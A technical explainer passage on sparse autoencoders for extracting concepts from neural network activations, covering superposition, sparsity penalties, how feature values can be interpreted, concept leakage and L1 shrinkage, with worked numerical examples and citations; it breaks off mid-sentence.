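# Sparsity, sign and range constraints in autoencoders that extract concepts from neural networks

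## How concept-extraction autoencoders work and why they need constraints

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can name, such as Arabic script, a legal citation or the colour red. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, but researchers have also used it to find which themes in news headlines are associated with reader engagement. Its results are mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts specified in advance. In one of the two, they were also worse at steering a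 model towards such concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the method is better suited to discovering concepts nobody had specified.

The directions an autoencoder extracts depend on the network being studied and on the rules the researcher sets for training. These rules specify how many directions can be combined in one sum, in which groupings, with what sign and within what range. They are needed because without any of them the method has no definite solution.

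### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes its input layer by layer. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of the input. A piece is a token (a word or part of a word) in a language model and may be a small patch in an image model. The activation passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. When the network applies a nonlinear function to each number in a vector separately, each position in that vector is called a neuron.

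Interpreting activations one neuron at a time fails more often than it works. Some neurons in image models respond to curves and little else, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

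The most widely cited explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. Only n directions in n dimensions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, the activation also has a small component along the directions of others. Interference stays low if each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that superposition requires far fewer active concepts than neurons, and far fewer neurons than concepts.

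Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to compress five input variables of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the variables were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the variables were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this result from toy networks carries over to real ones.

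Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions. After this argument and several failed attempts, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to train language models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed the activations of models that were already trained.

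### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction loss

Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the autoencoder have m hidden units, usually with m larger than n. The basic version consists of two equations and a cost:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Df = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

reconstruction loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder, in the top line, subtracts the same vector b from every activation and takes the dot product of the remainder with each row of the matrix E. It adds an offset from c to each dot product, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The result is f, a list of m feature values. The decoder multiplies each feature value fᵢ by a direction dᵢ, which is a column of the matrix D, and adds everything up to give the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and training adjusts E, D, b and c to make it small on average.

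A feature is one hidden unit and its decoder direction, and the m directions form the dictionary. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that may or may not be present in an input. They call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Many papers use "feature" for both features and concepts, which obscures the step of inferring from a numerical value whether a concept is present.

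Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use the same matrix to encode and decode, so the pattern that detects a feature is also the direction the feature contributes. Bricken and colleagues use two separate matrices. Both designs fix the length of the directions. Otherwise, training could keep halving every feature value and doubling every direction, which would lower a penalty on large feature values without changing x̂.

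Encoding is harder than decoding because the encoder must recover m numbers from only n, which is generally possible only if most of the m numbers are zero. Even then, finding the best solution exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The single pass through E approximates that solution and takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger methods partly because it scales to billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract information the network itself can't access.

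### Why reconstruction alone does not fix the answer

If training minimizes only reconstruction loss, an autoencoder with 2n features can reach zero loss by copying the activations of n neurons. It gives each neuron two features, one for its positive values and one, pointing in the opposite direction, for its negative values. These features are as polysemantic as the original neurons, so the autoencoder has not separated the concepts.

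The difficulty remains even with a better dictionary. Suppose the activation is x = (0.6, 0.8), the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. Here are three ways of writing x, where L0 is the number of non-zero feature values and L1 is the sum of their absolute values.

| Decomposition of x | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 d₃ | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
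| 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂ | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 d₃ − 0.6 d₁ − 0.8 d₂ | 3 | 3.4 | 0 |

Infinitely many other combinations also reconstruct x. For any number t, the sum t d₃ + (1 − t)(0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂) equals x exactly, and the rows of the table are the cases t = 1, t = 0 and t = 2. The reconstruction loss is zero for all of them, so selecting one takes an additional requirement, and the result depends on which requirement is used. Minimizing the L1 norm of the feature values gives 1.0 d₃. Minimizing the sum of their squares gives 0.3 d₁ + 0.4 d₂ + 0.5 d₃, in which all three features are active.

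In 1997, Lewicki and Sejnowski drew the same contrast in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, also with three axes in two dimensions, and explained it in terms of probability. Minimising L1 amounts to assuming, before training starts, that feature values follow a Laplacian distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero with occasional large values, while minimising the squares amounts to assuming a Gaussian.

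The assumption that the sparsest decomposition is best can be wrong. If d₁ stands for "red", d₂ for "square" and d₃ for "red square", the same input can be written as 1.0 d₃ or as 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂. The first has the lowest L0 and L1, but its "red" feature is zero even though the input is red. The second is better for someone who wants to detect red things.

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but training also has to find the directions, and these are just as underdetermined. Without the ReLU, D can be replaced by DR and f by R⁻¹f for any invertible matrix R without changing any reconstruction. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity under strict conditions. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the classical result that if the spark exceeds 2k, no activation has two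 different representations with at most k non-zero values each. In the example above, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee holds only for k = 1. There is one way to write x with a single feature, and more than one when two are allowed.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive the matching result for the dictionary. The distribution of the activations determines the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, when the activations are exact linear mixtures of at most k concepts, they cover all such mixtures, and the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k. Squires and Ravikumar add that the usual sparse autoencoder does not enforce the spark condition, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

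*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. With about 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more from run to run than those with TopK, which keeps the k largest feature values and zeroes the rest, even at equal sparsity. *PhysSAE* (2026) also reports low agreement in networks that solve physical equations. After the best possible pairing of features between two runs, the mean cosine similarity of their directions was about 0.35, where 1 would mean identical.

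Still, the features need not be arbitrary, because some recur in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in one language model and looked for its counterpart in a second model trained from a different random start. The two features' values had a correlation of 0.91. They chose this feature because it was easy to study, so the result doesn't show how many others recur. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the network uses, which seems right on present evidence.

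### From sparse coding to language models

The idea predates its use on neural networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places, angles and scales. They modelled 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs as sums of learned patterns, minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grew as activity spread across the patterns. The procedure learned 192 patterns from ten landscape photographs. Most were localised, oriented edges much like those the cortical cells respond to, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance and has no sparsity penalty, gave patterns that covered the whole patch and were unlike those any known cells respond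 to.

Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images made from components they had chosen, and it recovered those components even when they overlapped. Their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on dictionaries with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions, which is now the normal case. The coefficients could be positive or negative, and a separate optimisation computed them for each image.

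Autoencoders replaced that optimisation with a single pass. Peng and colleagues trace the version with an L1 penalty to 2011 work on images by Coates and Ng, and the version that keeps only the largest values to Makhzani and Frey a few years later. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the activations of a language model. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the sparse autoencoder a standard tool for this.

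Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with the two Pythia models and an L1 penalty. By an automated score, their features were far easier to explain than neurons, random directions or principal components, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. Scores also varied between features, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary. In a second test, the model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", and the experimenters tried to change its answer by overwriting feature values with those from a sentence about someone else. This took fewer changes with sparse features than with principal components, but the advantage disappeared when they trained a dictionary with the sparsity penalty set to zero. Larger penalties made reconstructions less accurate.

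Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller network in more detail, a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is only 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its value is above 5, so treating every non-zero value as a sign of Arabic script will often be wrong when the value is low.

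### Four constraints and five measures

A researcher can constrain four things about the feature values. The example with three directions shows what each can and cannot do.

The usual first constraint limits the number of active features. With a limit of one, only 1.0 d₃ is allowed. An L1 penalty also favors 1.0 d₃ without setting a limit, but it causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of the values that remain. A grouping constraint restricts which features may be active together. If d₃ may not appear alongside d₁ or d₂, then 1.0 d₃ and 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂ are both still allowed, but every mixture of them is ruled out.

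The sign constraint is weaker here. Requiring values of zero or more excludes 2 d₃ − 0.6 d₁ − 0.8 d₂ but still admits every t between 0 and 1. Most autoencoders impose this requirement by default through the ReLU, often with little discussion, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the treatment of sign among the properties that make it hard to analyse whether a dictionary is unique. Adding an upper limit of 1 excludes nothing more in this example, but restricting the values to 0 and 1 leaves only 1.0 d₃.

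Five measures recur in comparisons between constrained autoencoders:

- Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over a set of inputs.
- Variance explained is one minus the ratio of that error to the variance of the activations, so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always giving the mean activation.
- L0 is the number of features with a non-zero value on an input, usually averaged over many inputs.
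- The rise in the network's own loss is the amount by which its predictions get worse when x̂ takes the place of x inside the running network.
- The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a written explanation of a feature, predicts where the feature is active; Cunningham and colleagues compute it as the correlation between predicted and actual feature values.

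Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could replace a collection of checks, but did not find one. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed, and runs with hundreds of active features per token could score better than sparser ones. They instead relied on several checks, including reading the features by hand and testing the method on artificial data with known answers.

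## Deciding what a feature's value should mean

Before choosing a penalty or a range, a researcher has to decide what a feature's value should measure. Suppose a feature for the colour red has the value 0.4 on an image patch. This could mean that the patch is pale red, or that there is a 40% chance it is red. The definition of an interpretable feature by Peng and colleagues does not specify which meaning applies. The choice affects training because a constraint that suits one meaning can work against another.

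### Five readings

A feature's value is usually read as the strength of a concept. It is zero when the concept is absent and has no upper limit, and a value of 2 moves the reconstruction twice as far along the feature's direction as a value of 1. The value can instead be read as a signed position on an axis with two opposite ends, such as cold and hot. Zero is then ambiguous, since it can mean lukewarm or that the text has nothing to do with temperature.

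If a feature's value shows only whether a concept is present, it must be either 1 or 0. Binary autoencoders enforce this during training, and researchers apply the same reading to ordinary autoencoders by treating every value above zero as a 1. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) formalizes this reading by defining a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and comparing that set with the inputs on which a feature is active. A ReLU feature is active on the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature cannot pick out a cluster that other inputs surround. Several features can if all of them must be active, because each adds a boundary. But even several features combined this way cannot pick out a ring of examples without including whatever lies inside it. With TopK, a feature can have a positive score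 and still get the value zero because k other features scored higher, so zero need not mean that the concept is absent.

The remaining two readings treat a feature's value as an expression of uncertainty, either a probability, which runs from 0 to 1, or its logarithm, which runs from minus infinity to 0. The main argument for the logarithm is that some theoretical work connects a network's activations to log-posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities of concepts given the input.

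| Reading | Permitted range | What zero means | Quantity on which sparsity should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0 or more | The concept contributes nothing | Number of non-zero values, or their sum |
| Signed position | Any number | The midpoint, or the axis does not apply | Number of non-zero values, or the sum of their absolute values |
| Presence or absence | 0 or 1 | Absent | Number of ones |
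| Probability of presence | 0 to 1 | Certainly absent | Sum of the probabilities |
| Log-probability of presence | 0 or below | Certainly present | Sum of the exponentials of the values |
| Shares (special case) | 0 to 1, with a total of 1 | No share of the total | Number of non-zero shares |

A penalty on the wrong quantity can do the opposite of what the researcher wants. An L1 penalty pulls values towards zero. If the values are log-probabilities, it would favour solutions in which every concept is certainly present, because the natural logarithm of 1 is 0, while that of 0.01 is about −4.6. The penalty has to act on the probabilities, which are the exponentials of these values.

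L0 is also useless as a measure when feature values are probabilities. Researchers usually produce these probabilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and never returns exactly zero, so L0 would equal the size of the dictionary on every input. The sum of the probabilities is more informative because it equals the expected number of concepts present, even when the concepts depend on one another. For example, a thousand concepts with a probability of 0.002 each give an expected count of 2. However, penalising this sum also lowers probabilities that were correct.

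Shares suit only concepts that exclude one another. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a sigmoid for each independent concept and a softmax for each group of mutually exclusive concepts. The softmax forces the values in a group to sum to one. This is reasonable for "red", "green" and "blue" if every patch has exactly one of these colours. But a softmax over "red" and "square" would give a red square 0.5 for each, although it is fully red and fully square. If the group also included "large", a large red square would get about a third for each. An L1 penalty has no effect on shares because their sum is always one.

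### What makes a value a probability

A feature's value must meet three conditions to be read as a probability. It must lie between 0 and 1. It must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the inputs with the value 0.8 have the concept. It must also be coherent, so that the probabilities of a concept's possible values sum to 1.

Scaling a feature's values to lie between 0 and 1 is easy, but does not by itself make them probabilities. Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script has low values that are much less reliable than its high ones. If its largest value in the data were 10, dividing all values by 10 would put every result between 0 and 1. But only a quarter of tokens with results just above 0 would be in Arabic script, compared with nearly all tokens in the range around 0.55. If a new token then had a value of 20, dividing by this new maximum would halve every other token's "probability",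 although the evidence about those tokens had not changed.

Calibration is a much stronger requirement, but a calibrated feature can still be useless. Arabic script makes up a 0.0013 share of that dataset, so a feature with the value 0.0013 on every token would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish any token from another.

Calibration also does not guarantee coherence. For example, in a set of objects that is half red and half green, a "red" feature might have the value 0.9 on half of the objects, of which 90% are red, and 0.1 on the rest, of which 10% are red. A "green" feature might have the value 0.5 on every object. Both features are calibrated, but their values sum to 1.4 on the first group and 0.6 on the second. Dividing each pair of values by its sum would restore coherence but, in this example, would spoil the calibration. Values need to sum to 1 only across alternatives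 within one concept, so "red" and "square" can both have a probability of 0.9.

### The network's belief and the labellers' answers

Calibration compares probabilities with labels showing which inputs have the concept, and people usually supply those labels. How often human labellers find a concept can differ from the probability implicit in the network's predictions.

Suppose a language model has processed the words "She walked to the bank". If 90% of the probability it gives to possible continuations fits a financial bank and 10% fits a riverbank, its degree of belief in the riverbank is 0.1. Labellers who read the whole passage, in which she goes on to cast a fishing line, will all choose the riverbank. The model can still be well calibrated if about one in ten such sentences is about a river. Labellers may also disagree even after reading the whole passage. If six out of ten find a remark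 sarcastic, the 0.6 reflects their disagreement about what counts as sarcasm, and a network could still treat the remark as certainly sarcastic.

Someone who wants to detect sarcasm in a collection of messages should fit feature values to human labels. But this would hide the network's mistakes, so predicting what the network will do requires values that match its confidence that a message is sarcastic, even when it is wrong.

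Recovering that belief from activations alone may be impossible. Squires and Ravikumar give an example in which an activation takes one of two values, u and v, each half of the time. In one explanation, concept a is present in three quarters of cases, producing u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while concept b is present in the remaining quarter and always produces v. Given v, a and b are equally probable. In another explanation, one concept always produces u and another always produces v, so v identifies its concept with certainty. Both explanations give the same distribution of activations, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the posterior at v should be 0.5 or 1.

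Even where the conditions for a unique dictionary hold, Squires and Ravikumar's guarantee does not determine the scale or sign of each feature. If a feature's value represents a strength, rescaling it only changes the unit, like converting a length from metres to feet. Rescaling also preserves the distinction between zero and non-zero, and changing the sign of a signed axis only swaps its ends. A probability cannot be rescaled in this way, since doubling 0.8 gives 1.6. Fixing the length of each direction sets the scale by convention, but the value then measures how far the feature moves the reconstruction, which may be unrelated to how probable the concept is.

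### What ordinary feature values track

Most autoencoders treat a feature's value as a strength by default, and researchers then interpret the feature from its highest values. This is safe only if lower values indicate less of the same concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) examined this in autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. For four features with simple interpretations, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the text matched the interpretation at about 1,000 activations of each.

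For four features, Templeton and colleagues found that strong values matched the interpretation closely and weaker values matched it less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and one for transit infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. The researchers chose features that were easy to interpret, so the four are not a representative sample.

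*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different kind of network. One feature had its highest values on text about nuclear weapons and lower values on text about international conflict more broadly. Another had its highest values on text about the Space Shuttle. Its lower values included a "shuttle" unrelated to space and the word "enterprise" in a mention of the USS *Enterprise*, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with one of the space shuttles.

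High and low values of a feature therefore often mean different things, but the reason is unclear. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the network may use the size of a value to represent confidence, or that a feature may be most active on central examples of a concept and weakly active on related ones. They also mention autoencoder errors, interference and slightly wrong interpretations, and do not choose among these possibilities. Different cases support different explanations. A text about another landmark in San Francisco is usually not ambiguous, so relatedness explains the bridge feature's low values better than uncertainty does. "Enterprise" could refer to a spacecraft or a ship, so uncertainty is plausible there. A written character either belongs to the Arabic script or does not, so low values of the Arabic feature can hardly measure how Arabic a character is.

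A short calculation suggests that a feature's value will mix intensity and certainty. Suppose a concept is present with probability p and has an average strength s when present. An encoder that estimates its strength with the smallest possible squared error must output the average over both possibilities, which is p × s. A value of 2 can then mean that the concept is certainly present with strength 2, or that it has an even chance of being present with strength 4. This encoder would be trained on the true strengths. A sparse autoencoder has only the activation to reconstruct, so its loss does even less to separate intensity from certainty.

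How much a feature's low values matter depends on whether every activation counts equally or larger ones count more. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because it fits only very high values, which the poster estimates by eye at less than 10% of the feature's activations. A reply to the post says that removing small values harms the language model's predictions less than removing large ones, and proposes dividing the sum of the feature's values on text about the bridge by the sum of all its values. That ratio is sensible if the value means strength, since it gives most weight to the activations that contribute most. It doesn't help someone who reads every non-zero value as "present", because each false alarm then counts the same, however small its value.

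Raising the threshold is a partial remedy. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding small values down to zero can make features more specific without much increase in reconstruction error. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues instead compare the full distributions of a feature's values on different concepts, so their score uses differences in size as well as whether the feature is active. It is harder to establish what a zero means than what a high value means. Checking a zero requires finding inputs that contain the concept and seeing whether the feature is active on them, and Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring this than specificity.

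### Concept leakage

Researchers train concept bottleneck models from the start to output probabilities as scores. Such a model predicts a list of named concepts from an input and then predicts a label, such as the species of a bird, from the concept scores. People choose the concepts beforehand and supply labelled examples of each, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without such examples. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes each score as an approximation to the probability that the concept is present, given the input.

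These scores carry information beyond the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score images of handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no fours or fives, and odd and even digits were equally common. They then froze the network and trained a second one to tell odd from even using only the two scores. Since neither concept was present, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

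This happens because a score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which varies with the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction of greatest variance, and a classifier given only that position could tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy. This problem, known as concept leakage, is separate from poor calibration. The correct probability was zero for every image, so scores of 0.001 and 0.01 would both look nearly right in a calibration check, but a second network can still use the difference between them.

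Even a perfectly calibrated probability can leak information about something other than its concept. Suppose half of all photographs show stripes and half are blurred, independently of each other. A calibrated score for stripes might be 0.99 or 0.01 on sharp photographs and 0.6 or 0.4 on blurred ones. We could then tell from the score whether a photograph is blurred, which we couldn't tell from knowing whether it shows stripes.

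*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage by comparing a score with the true concept, using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score has concepts-task leakage if it has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does, and interconcept leakage if it has more with another concept than the true concept does. The paper's medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may lead the model to store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

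Replacing the scores with 0 or 1 removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with graded scores on two artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. With thresholded scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Parisini and colleagues state that models trained separately on binary concepts cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts can together capture a good deal about the data. The two positions are compatible because Parisini and colleagues count as leakage only the information a score adds to the true concept, and the true values of many arbitrary concepts can already be informative.

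A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a third design. The third design scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the comparison is no evidence that a probabilistic design prevents leakage.

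Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage must lose accuracy as a result. In one test, models had to identify birds with only 22 labelled concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers reached 73% accuracy, against 48% for a model designed to prevent leakage, and detected the concepts about equally well. It also improved more when the experimenter corrected its concept scores. This required an extra training penalty for mistakes the model made when given the true values of all concepts. Without that penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

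The argument is convincing for someone who wants accurate predictions, but less so for someone who wants to interpret a score. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign when information about a concept stays in a known part of the representation and the remaining information is elsewhere. He compares this to the search for sparse autoencoder features that respond to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder has no labels to enforce that condition, and its reconstruction loss requires the values to reflect a concept's strength as well as its presence. If two activations contain 3 and 6 units of the same direction, the values must be close to 3 and 6, even if the concept is certainly present in both. This extra information is harmless when the value stands for a strength, but it causes an error when someone squeezes the values into the range from 0 to 1 and calls them probabilities. A researcher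 who needs both strength and probability should use two numbers for each concept.

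## L1 penalties and their successors

The simplest way to make feature values sparse is to add a penalty on their size to the reconstruction loss. Bricken et al. (2023) and Cunningham et al. (2023) both used an L1 penalty. It makes most feature values exactly zero, but it also shrinks the rest, so they understate the strengths they are meant to measure. The methods that replaced it are designed to keep the zeros without shrinking the other values.

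### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

Suppose the activation is a single number x and the autoencoder has one feature, with direction 1 and a value z of zero or more. The loss is

(x − z)² + λz

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Raising z slightly lowers the squared error at a rate of 2(x − z) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The trade is worthwhile until the two rates are equal, which happens at z = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, even the first small step away from zero costs more than it saves, so z stays at zero. The solution is therefore

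z = max(0, x − λ/2)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Small inputs become exactly zero, and every larger input loses the same amount, λ/2.

A squared penalty, λz², behaves differently near zero. Its rate of increase is 2λz, which vanishes as z approaches zero, so the first small step is almost free. The solution is z = x/(1 + λ), which is positive whenever x is. An L0 penalty, by contrast, charges a fixed λ for any non-zero value. It leaves z equal to x if x² is greater than λ and sets it to zero otherwise. With λ = 0.2, the three penalties give these values:

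| x | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The same formulas hold for an activation with many numbers and a direction of length 1, with x replaced by their dot product. In the earlier example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 1.0 with d₃. With λ = 0.2, the value of d₃ falls from 1.0 to 0.9, which lowers the total loss from 0.20 to 0.19 and leaves an error of (0.06, 0.08). Raising d₁ or d₂ from zero would lower the squared error at rates of only 0.12 and 0.16, less than the penalty rate of 0.2, so both stay at exactly zero. With a squared penalty of the same strength, d₁, d₂ and d₃ are all active, at about 0.27, 0.36 and 0.45.

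A ReLU with an offset of −λ/2 can perform soft thresholding in one step. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) points out that a ReLU with an offset is equivalent to a shrinking function for positive values. When many directions overlap, a single pass through the encoder only approximates the best solution, but the offsets still tend to subtract something from every active value.

### The penalty as an assumption about feature values

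The L1 loss also follows from an assumption about how feature values are distributed. Lewicki and Sejnowski's Laplacian distribution allows both signs. When values can't be negative, its counterpart is the exponential distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−z/s), where s is the average value. Suppose also that x equals z plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The negative logarithm of the probability of x given z is then (x − z)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and that of the density of z is z/s plus a constant. Adding the two and multiplying by 2σ² gives

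(x − z)² + (2σ²/s) z

plus a constant that doesn't affect the solution. This is the L1 loss with λ = 2σ²/s, so minimising it finds the most probable value of z. A large λ amounts to expecting noisy activations or small feature values.

The exact zeros appear because minimizing the loss selects the single most probable value given x, which can be zero even though the exponential distribution gives no special weight to zero. If the encoder instead gave the average of all possible values given x, weighted by their probabilities, the result would be above zero for every x.

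An L1 penalty with one λ for all features amounts to assuming that the features are independent, that they have the same average value, and that small positive values are more common than large ones. This fits rare concepts badly. Suppose a feature should be 5 on tokens in Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, and zero on all others. Its average value is 0.0065. An exponential distribution with that average gives values of 5 or more a probability of about 10⁻³³⁴. Raising the average to 5 makes such values common, but the feature would then be above 0.5 on 90% of tokens.

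A concept's rarity and strength are better described separately, with a small probability that the concept is present and a distribution for its strength when it is, because no single average fits both. An L0 penalty is closer to this description because it adds the same amount for every active feature, regardless of the size of the feature's value.

### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, examined how much the penalty lowers feature values in practice. They first solved the case of a single concept present with probability p. The probability cancels out of the solution, so the penalty should lower rare and common features by the same amount. That amount was λn/2 because they divided the squared error by the number of dimensions, n. With their experimental settings, λ = 0.002 and n = 512, every active value should fall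 by about 0.5, and features that never exceed 0.5 would disappear.

Wright and Sharkey trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations in the first five layers and 99.5% in the last.

To repair trained autoencoders, they froze the encoder so that the same features stayed active on the same inputs. They then multiplied each feature's value by a learned factor and continued training without the sparsity penalty. On average, this lowered the squared error by 6%. The reconstructions had also raised the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the repair reversed 16% of that rise. When they also retrained the decoder, the figures were 9% and 24%. Retraining the encoder as well greatly increased the number of active features, which freezing it was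 meant to prevent.

Multiplying each feature by a single factor can't fully reverse soft thresholding, because smaller values need larger factors. Returning 0.9 to 1.0 takes a factor of 1.11, while returning 2.9 to 3.0 takes 1.03. Features with low average values should therefore need larger factors, and in the fifth layer they did. But common features also needed larger factors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factor and the logarithm of frequency. The calculation for a single feature doesn't predict this relationship, so it explains only part of what happens in a real autoencoder.

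*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a more direct test, which keeps the decoder and the choice of active features fixed and searches for the non-negative feature values that best reconstruct each input. For an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the feature values by nearly a quarter on average. The search also improved a TopK autoencoder's reconstructions but did not change its average feature value.

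The rise in average values is better evidence of shrinkage than the 91% figure. A separate search for each input corrects every kind of error in the values, including errors from an imprecise encoder, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the penalty. The TopK result serves as a control, since TopK does not penalize size and its values showed no consistent bias.

How much shrinkage matters depends on how the values are used. Shrinkage subtracts a constant, which distorts the ratio between two inputs' values for the same feature, whereas lowering both by the same percentage would preserve it. With λ = 0.2, true strengths of 0.2 and 1.0 become 0.1 and 0.9, so a fivefold difference looks ninefold. Reading the values as probabilities causes a different problem, because a value of 0.9 may reflect the penalty rather than uncertainty.

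### Long directions, dead features and the choice of λ

Keeping every direction at length 1 closes the loophole of shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to match. The usual procedure rescales the directions after each training step and removes the part of each update that would only lengthen or shorten them. An alternative from Anthropic, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, attribute to Conerly and colleagues, multiplies each feature value by the length of its direction inside the penalty:

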